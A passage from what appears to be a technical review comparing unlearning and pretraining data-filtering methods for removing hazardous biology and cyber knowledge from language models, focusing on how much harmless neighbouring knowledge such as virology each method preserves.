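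The damage also depends on how a method uses the retain set. With the coarse set, methods that trained the model on the correct answers in the retain set did more damage than those that kept its predictions or activations close to the original model's.

SUITE also adds questions to the forget set that give the fact and ask for the topic, so its results may not be due to the retain questions alone. None of the topics is hazardous. Besides the *Challenger* disaster, they are the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, each with 25 target facts. People can specify exactly which facts belong on such a list, which they can't do for dangerous virology.

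#### Extra weight for the nearest examples

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, changed only how often each retain example appears in training. They found that the examples closest to the forget set, judged by the model's own activations, lost the most during unlearning. They therefore ranked all retain examples by distance and gave example *x* the weight

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\alpha\,|R|}\Big),$$

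where |*R*| is the size of the retain set. Only the closest share α gets extra weight, and β sets how much. If β were 2, the very nearest example would appear about three times as often as a distant one.

This weighting is part of their method, Knowledge Association Reinforcement Unlearning (KARU), which uses reinforcement learning to penalise the words that carry a target fact. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a test about real people. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduces.

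| Method | Target facts | Neighbouring facts | Neighbour points lost per target point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.9 | 87.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 0.92 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 0.34 |
| PALU | 38.0 | 76.6 | 0.28 |
| KARU without extra weights | 22.1 | 65.3 | 0.41 |
| KARU with extra weights | 22.6 | 71.1 | 0.30 |

(PALU makes the model's predictions less certain at the words that reveal a target fact.)

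Gradient ascent has the best neighbour score of any unlearned model in the table, but it is the least precise because it harmed neighbouring facts almost as much as the target. PALU has the lowest ratio of neighbour harm to target harm, but it removed much less of the target knowledge than KARU, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better.

The two KARU rows make a fair comparison because forgetting is almost equal and only the weighting differs. The loss on neighbouring facts fell by about a quarter with both reinforcement learning algorithms, from 22.3 points to 16.5 with the first and from 26.0 to 19.9 with the second. This is the evidence that best isolates how the choice of retain examples reduces damage. However, Xu and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge, and most of the loss on neighbouring facts remained.

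#### Can both findings be right?

The later studies don't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because none of them compared Wikitext with close text under RMU on WMDP. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, RMU was the only method whose forgetting did not improve with the detailed dataset, so RMU may gain less than other methods from close examples. Text format could also matter, since whole papers on general biology and on dangerous viruses share far more incidental wording than short questions do.

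Close examples don't always help other methods much either. Ko and colleagues found this when they added known failures to LLMU's retain set. Su and colleagues' damage predictor might help developers choose better examples.

An experiment could settle much of this by unlearning hazardous biology twice with the same method, once with Wikitext as the retain set and once with harmless biology, and comparing the two models' virology scores at the same WMDP score.

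### Sparse autoencoders

RMU disturbs all of a layer's activations on a hazardous text. A narrower intervention would change only the parts that represent the hazardous subject. These are hard to find because a model represents many more concepts than a layer has activations, so each activation helps represent several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that untangles them. It turns a layer's activations *h* into a much longer list of features *a*, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

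$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero, and training adjusts the *W* and *b* values to minimize

$$\|\hat{h} - h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Because few features are active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as infection or encryption. Researchers can then turn down the features linked to a hazardous subject.

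An early attempt, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, turned the chosen features down wherever they appeared. It caused substantial side effects and did worse than RMU.

#### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the whole question before intervening. Its method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), selects features that are much more active on the forget set than on Wikitext. For each question, DSG calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. If that share exceeds a threshold that only 5% of Wikitext passages exceed, DSG sets the selected features to a large negative value throughout the question, and otherwise it changes nothing.

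DSG and RMU were tested on Gemma-2-2B-it, using only the questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, so every score starts at 100%. Each method used the settings that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping 99% of the accuracy on selected MMLU subjects. DSG lowered the hazardous biology score to 29.6%, and RMU to 50.0%.

After biology removal, the retention test covered history, computer science, geography and human aging. After cyber removal, biology replaced computer science. The test thus left out the targeted field each time, so DSG's scores of 98% to 100% don't show whether its biology removal spares virology, or even ordinary biology.

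In another experiment in the same study, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching the features' written descriptions for "Biology", without using any hazardous texts. This version also outperformed RMU. A filter aimed at biology in general can therefore do well on this test, which doesn't show whether a model has lost only hazardous biology or the whole subject.

DSG preserved closely related knowledge on another benchmark, MUSE, where the model had to forget some BBC news articles and remember others. It lowered the knowledge score from 29.5 to 0.4 for the forgotten articles, but only from 26.8 to 25.7 for the retained ones. Gradient difference removed about as much, with a score of 0.7 on the forgotten articles, but it lowered the retained score to 7.8. When DSG targeted the Harry Potter novels, the model kept all its knowledge of a fan wiki about them.

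So a check of this kind can separate similar texts, but in the MUSE tests its threshold came from the same retained collection that the test questions covered. For hazardous biology, the threshold came from Wikitext. Setting it with harmless virology and testing on other virology questions would show whether the success carries over to biology.

#### CRISP

DSG leaves the model's weights alone, so it suits only models that a developer runs itself. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use sparse autoencoders to change the weights:

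1. They pick the features that are active on many more tokens of hazardous text than of harmless text from the same field, and keep those whose total activation is also much higher on the hazardous text.
2. They fine-tune the model to lower these features on hazardous text.
3. A retain term keeps activations on the harmless text close to their original values, and another term does the same for 20 sentences about the field, to keep the model's writing coherent.

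The harmless texts are the general biology and computing collections that Li and colleagues left unused, so CRISP combines narrow features with close retain text. The study doesn't separate the two effects in its main comparison. These are the results, in percent:

| Model and method | WMDP biology | High school and college biology | WMDP cyber | High school and college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
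| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 41.0 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 30.8 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 33.7 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 29.4 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 33.9 | 39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 28.9 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 28.7 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 38 |

RMU and ELM removed the same amount of hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma, but RMU kept 8 more points on ordinary biology. ELM's loss there looks like broad damage, because it removed 49% of the above-chance accuracy both in biology and on MMLU as a whole.

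CRISP lost the least biology on both models. On Llama it also removed the most hazardous knowledge, so its small loss there wasn't due to weak forgetting. But Ashuach and colleagues used only half of the biology questions, about 227, for the final test, so scores must differ by 8 or 9 points for the difference to be statistically significant. CRISP's lead over ELM is significant on both models, but its lead of about 6 points over RMU is not. The computer science test has only 100 questions, too few to rank the methods.

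The retention scores also leave out virology, medicine and computer security. RMU preserved most of Zephyr's college biology but reduced its virology score to the level of guessing, so a good score in school and college biology doesn't show that CRISP spares virology.

The study also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate, from 0 to 2, the fluency of texts that the models wrote about topics such as genetics and infection. After biology unlearning, Llama's average fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP, 0.56 with RMU and 0.25 with ELM. CRISP did the least harm, but the model still wrote noticeably less fluently about subjects that a biology student might ask about.

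### ELM's own results

ELM aims at precision by changing a model's predictions only where an expert and a novice would differ. For a text *X*, Gandikota and colleagues define the target as

$$P_{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid \text{novice})}{P(X \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where η sets the strength. If the novice and expert introductions make a word equally likely, the ratio is 1 and that word's probability stays the same. In principle this spares ordinary language. But experts also use more harmless technical terms, so the formula may well suppress some of those too.

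On Zephyr, ELM lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.7% and MMLU from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU lowered them to 30.5% and 57.5%, so ELM preserved no more general knowledge at a similar level of forgetting. ELM did leave the model more fluent on erased subjects. The perplexity of its text on those subjects, measured with another language model, was 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the original model.

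Gandikota and colleagues also tested larger models than most studies. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82.7% to 33.1% on hazardous biology and lost only 2.4 points on MMLU. Llama-3-70B ended with a similar score on hazardous knowledge. The main comparison has no separate scores for virology, biology or computer security, so it doesn't show whether larger models retain more knowledge of subjects close to the hazardous material.

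ELM's developers reported slight losses in related subjects, but Diamant and colleagues got much worse results with Zephyr, as did Ashuach and colleagues with Gemma. ELM's precision therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

### Results side by side

CRISP has the best record in school and college biology, and the benefit of giving extra weight to retain examples close to the hazardous material has been isolated most clearly. Neither approach has a published virology or computer security score. AGTAO kept all of Zephyr's computer security score, which is the strongest result on a closely related subject, but it still needs replication.

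In the table, losses on hazardous knowledge and on MMLU subjects are shares of above-chance accuracy. In the last four rows, losses are shares of the original score, because those tests have no fixed guessing rate. Only rows with the same study, model and target can be compared.

| Study | Method | Model | Target | Target lost (%) | Close subject | Close subject lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
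| Li and colleagues | SCRUB | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | 51 | Virology | 44 |
| Li and colleagues | RMU | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | 84 | Virology | 97 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | ELM | Gemma-2-2B | Hazardous biology | 91 | School and college biology | 49 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | RMU | Gemma-2-2B | Hazardous biology | 91 | School and college biology | 21 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | CRISP | Gemma-2-2B | Hazardous biology | 85 | School and college biology | 3 |
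| Ashuach and colleagues | ELM | Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous biology | 62 | School and college biology | 28 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous biology | 78 | School and college biology | 17 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous biology | 86 | School and college biology | 5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | DSG | Gemma-2-2B-it | Hazardous biology | 94 | None tested | – |
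| Peleg and colleagues | Gradient difference, coarse set | Llama-3.2-3B | *Challenger* disaster | 84 | Harmless questions at all distances | 53 |
| Peleg and colleagues | Gradient difference, SUITE | Llama-3.2-3B | *Challenger* disaster | 96 | Harmless questions at all distances | 12 |
| Xu and colleagues | KARU without extra weights | Llama-3-8B | Facts about real people | 71 | Neighbouring facts | 25 |
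| Xu and colleagues | KARU with extra weights | Llama-3-8B | Facts about real people | 71 | Neighbouring facts | 19 |

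## Would the neighbouring subjects suffer under any form of removal?

Some loss in neighbouring subjects is probably unavoidable, but it looks small where researchers have measured it. The best evidence comes from models that never learned the removed material. Language models trained without medical text, for example, did only slightly worse in biology. But no study seems to report how much harmless virology such a model keeps, so it is still unclear how much of RMU's virology loss was avoidable.

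### What a model that never saw the texts can show

Filtering hazardous texts out of the data before training produces something close to the ideal in privacy research on unlearning, which is a model trained only on the retain set.

Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be an ordinary model's accuracy in harmless virology, *A*<sub>f</sub> the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on filtered data, and *A*<sub>u</sub> the ordinary model's accuracy after unlearning. Then

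$$A_0 - A_u = (A_0 - A_f) + (A_f - A_u).$$

The first bracket is the loss from leaving the texts out of training, and the second is the extra damage from the unlearning method. If the filtered model retained its virology knowledge but had as little knowledge of hazardous biology as the unlearned model, the method would account for nearly all of the unlearned model's loss in virology.

A loss in the filtered model would be harder to interpret, because a crude filter discards ordinary virology lectures along with dangerous papers, and a better one might have kept the lectures. For a given amount of hazardous knowledge removed, the filtered model's loss is therefore an upper limit on the unavoidable loss.

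### Filtering out dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 key terms from the WMDP biology forget set. Their strong filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a shorter final stage, which had more scientific text.

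The weak filter treated the main data in the same way. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | WMDP biology, standard form | WMDP biology, options hidden | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

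In the standard form of the test, the strong filter removed 46% of the above-chance score, compared with the 84% that RMU removed from Zephyr-7B. The second test scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can't compare the options. The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on this test.

O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college biology questions. They show this score only in a chart, and they report no apparent loss only for abilities outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of their retention measures because both overlap with WMDP. That omission leaves a large gap in the comparison, because Zephyr also kept most of its high school and college biology after RMU.

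The overall MMLU score is only weak evidence about virology. With the weak filter, it fell by only 0.1 points, so virology can't have fallen by more than about 8 points if no other subject improved. But some subjects probably did improve, because the filtered and unfiltered models come from separate training runs. Another version used the classifier in both stages and so removed less than the weak filter, yet it scored almost a point lower on MMLU, at 43.9%, which suggests that differences of that size may be chance.

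#### A very broad filter

The blocklist removed much more than dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues tested it on labelled documents, only 44% of those it flagged contained the targeted knowledge. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medical and biological writing.

If the strongly filtered model did poorly at virology, the breadth of the filter could explain it. Good performance would be impressive, because the model would have learned the subject from text the blocklist missed.

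With the weak filter, the researchers also kept the share of scientific text similar by replacing the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The model was therefore trained on extra harmless text close to the hazardous topics, much as an unlearned model would be if its retain set included ordinary virology.

#### Reading about a subject without knowing it

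The same study applied Circuit Breaking, which works like Representation Rerouting, to the unfiltered model. It affected general abilities about as little as filtering did, but the circuit-broken and filtered models behaved differently when the prompt contained the answer to a question.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but the models with Circuit Breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer.

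A developer may want a model to fail these questions, since they concern biological threats, but the result shows that the two approaches have different effects. Filtering leaves a model without certain facts but still able to read about the subject, while Circuit Breaking also interferes with reading. If that interference spreads to harmless virology, a doctor who pastes in an abstract about a vaccine would get worse help than from a filtered model. Circuit Breaking itself would be responsible for that loss, since a model can evidently lack the facts and still read the text.

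### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Several developers have said that they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of how they judged the results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues gave more detail about experiments at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the model size only as "medium".

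Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Chen and colleagues used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions as the closest harmless subjects, and found no significant drop at the filter setting they chose. This is one of the few results that cover ordinary chemistry after an attempt to remove weapons knowledge, although chemistry isn't reported separately from biology.

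They also compared filters and settings by their effect on chemistry and biology. This is a better way to protect neighbouring knowledge than tuning on general abilities, which is what most unlearning studies do. The comparison also showed that filters that were too aggressive mainly hurt both subjects.

However, the test was easy to pass. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above random guessing on WMDP, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and two-thirds of that remained after filtering. If the harmless test consisted of MMLU's 757 high school and college questions in the two subjects, a drop of 4 or 5 points could also be mistaken for random variation, even though it could be a large share of what a weak model knows.

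### Removing a whole subject

Other researchers removed an entire field and measured the effect on neighbouring fields. This is a harsher test because the model loses everything from the removed field that would have helped it with the others.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) with two data filters as ways to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

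SGTM keeps the biology articles but confines what the model learns from them to a small set of weights. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for biology.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change.
3. On some of the other articles, the model trains with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to work without it.
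4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The model was too small for WMDP, so they measured prediction error on held-out articles. To make the errors easier to interpret, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating error ℓ to training compute *C*:

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}.$$

They used this curve to find the compute *C*<sub>eq</sub> at which ordinary training would reach the same error as the altered model. The compute penalty is 1 − *C*<sub>eq</sub>/*C*, so a penalty of 7% means that ordinary training would have done as well with 7% less compute. These are the penalties, in percent:

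| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

(A negative penalty is an improvement. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the ordinary one, so they spent more of them on other subjects.)

The weak filter gives the most direct estimate of unavoidable spillover in any of these studies. The model trained on all the medicine and chemistry articles, but did slightly worse on those subjects when the biology articles were removed. Shilov and colleagues regard this as inherent in removing biology, and expect a perfect filter to have a larger effect because some biology remained in the other articles. The extra training on other subjects probably also made the measured loss smaller.

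The model trained with the strict filter never saw the articles on those subjects, so its 67% isn't spillover in the same sense. SGTM's 38% is harder to attribute to a single cause. SGTM removed more biology than the weak filter, which may have lowered performance on the related subjects more, but it also made the model worse at general subjects, so some of the penalty probably comes from the method.

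#### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, then tested the models on biology. One filter removed whole documents, while the other removed individual tokens, so a mostly harmless page could lose a medical phrase and keep the rest.

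With token filtering, the largest model scored near chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, the two medical exams. Its biology score on MMLU fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects didn't fall. At least at this size, a model can therefore lose nearly all measurable medical knowledge while losing little knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at many filter settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. So part of the damage to neighbouring subjects can come from imprecise removal, even when a model has never seen the removed material.

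In their written test, the filtered models answered common health questions much less coherently as well as less accurately, and some got stuck repeating a word. Their answers to general requests were nearly as good as before. A model can thus write badly about a subject because it never learned it, so incoherent answers like RMU's gibberish don't prove on their own that a method has damaged the model.

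### Virology and cybersecurity papers

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering both the biology and the cyber parts of WMDP. It compares data filtering with a method that stores each restricted field in a separate module, which the developer can switch off. The restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The main models had 800 million weights, and a further experiment used models with up to 5 billion.

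The filtered models did as well on the remaining material as an ordinary model with 99% of the training compute, and the modular ones came close. But that material combines educational web pages, general scientific papers and code in other languages, and the main results give a single score for all of it. Like overall MMLU, this average could hide a large loss in a small field such as immunology. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible for any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily.

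Protein models show how well removal can work when the boundary is clear. These models learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text, and databases record which proteins come from viruses. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins.

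Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein. Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained without viral proteins achieved only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99% of it on all others. The models' error in predicting hidden parts of non-viral sequences also barely changed.

Text has no such labels. A lecture on influenza can contain the same sentences as a hazardous paper, so these results can't be carried over to virology in language models. The non-viral score is also an average over a very broad group of proteins.

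### No score for harmless virology

These studies share the reporting weakness of the unlearning papers, though several do test a related subject. Roland and colleagues do score virology in models that were meant to keep it, but they treat the field as a whole, without separating harmless from hazardous material. None of the five text studies gives a score for harmless virology after removing the hazardous kind:

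| Study | Closest harmless subject tested | Treatment of virology |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | High school and college biology | Left out of the retention measures |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemistry and biology combined | No separate score |
| Shilov and colleagues | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Removed with biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Biology | Removed with medicine |
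| Roland and colleagues | None separately | Kept or removed as a whole |

Computer security has the same problem. Roland and colleagues removed the whole field, and nobody reports whether a model trained without attack techniques keeps its defensive knowledge.

Two of the studies, one by Shilov and colleagues and one by Rathi and Radford, could have compared the approaches directly because both applied RMU to their unfiltered models. They used it to compare how durable the removal was, and neither reports how RMU affected the neighbouring subjects.

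Comparing the filtered models' results with RMU's losses on Zephyr would be misleading. Most of the filtered models are much smaller than Zephyr, and the two tested on WMDP showed a smaller drop in hazardous knowledge on the standard form of the test. The material removed also ranges from weapons texts to the whole of medicine, and prediction error can't be converted into an exam score.

The indirect evidence still suggests that RMU does avoidable damage. Removing all of biology did little harm to medicine and chemistry, and basic virology appears in plenty of texts unrelated to weapons, most of which a precise filter should leave in place. But basic virology is much closer to dangerous virology than medicine is to biology as a whole, so the unavoidable loss in basic virology could be larger.

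O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test this directly. They could apply RMU to the unfiltered model until it matched a filtered one on hazardous biology, then give both the same harmless virology questions. If only the RMU model failed, RMU would be the cause. If both failed, the next step would be to test the released model with the narrowest filter, which removed only 0.9% of the main training documents, before concluding that the loss was unavoidable.
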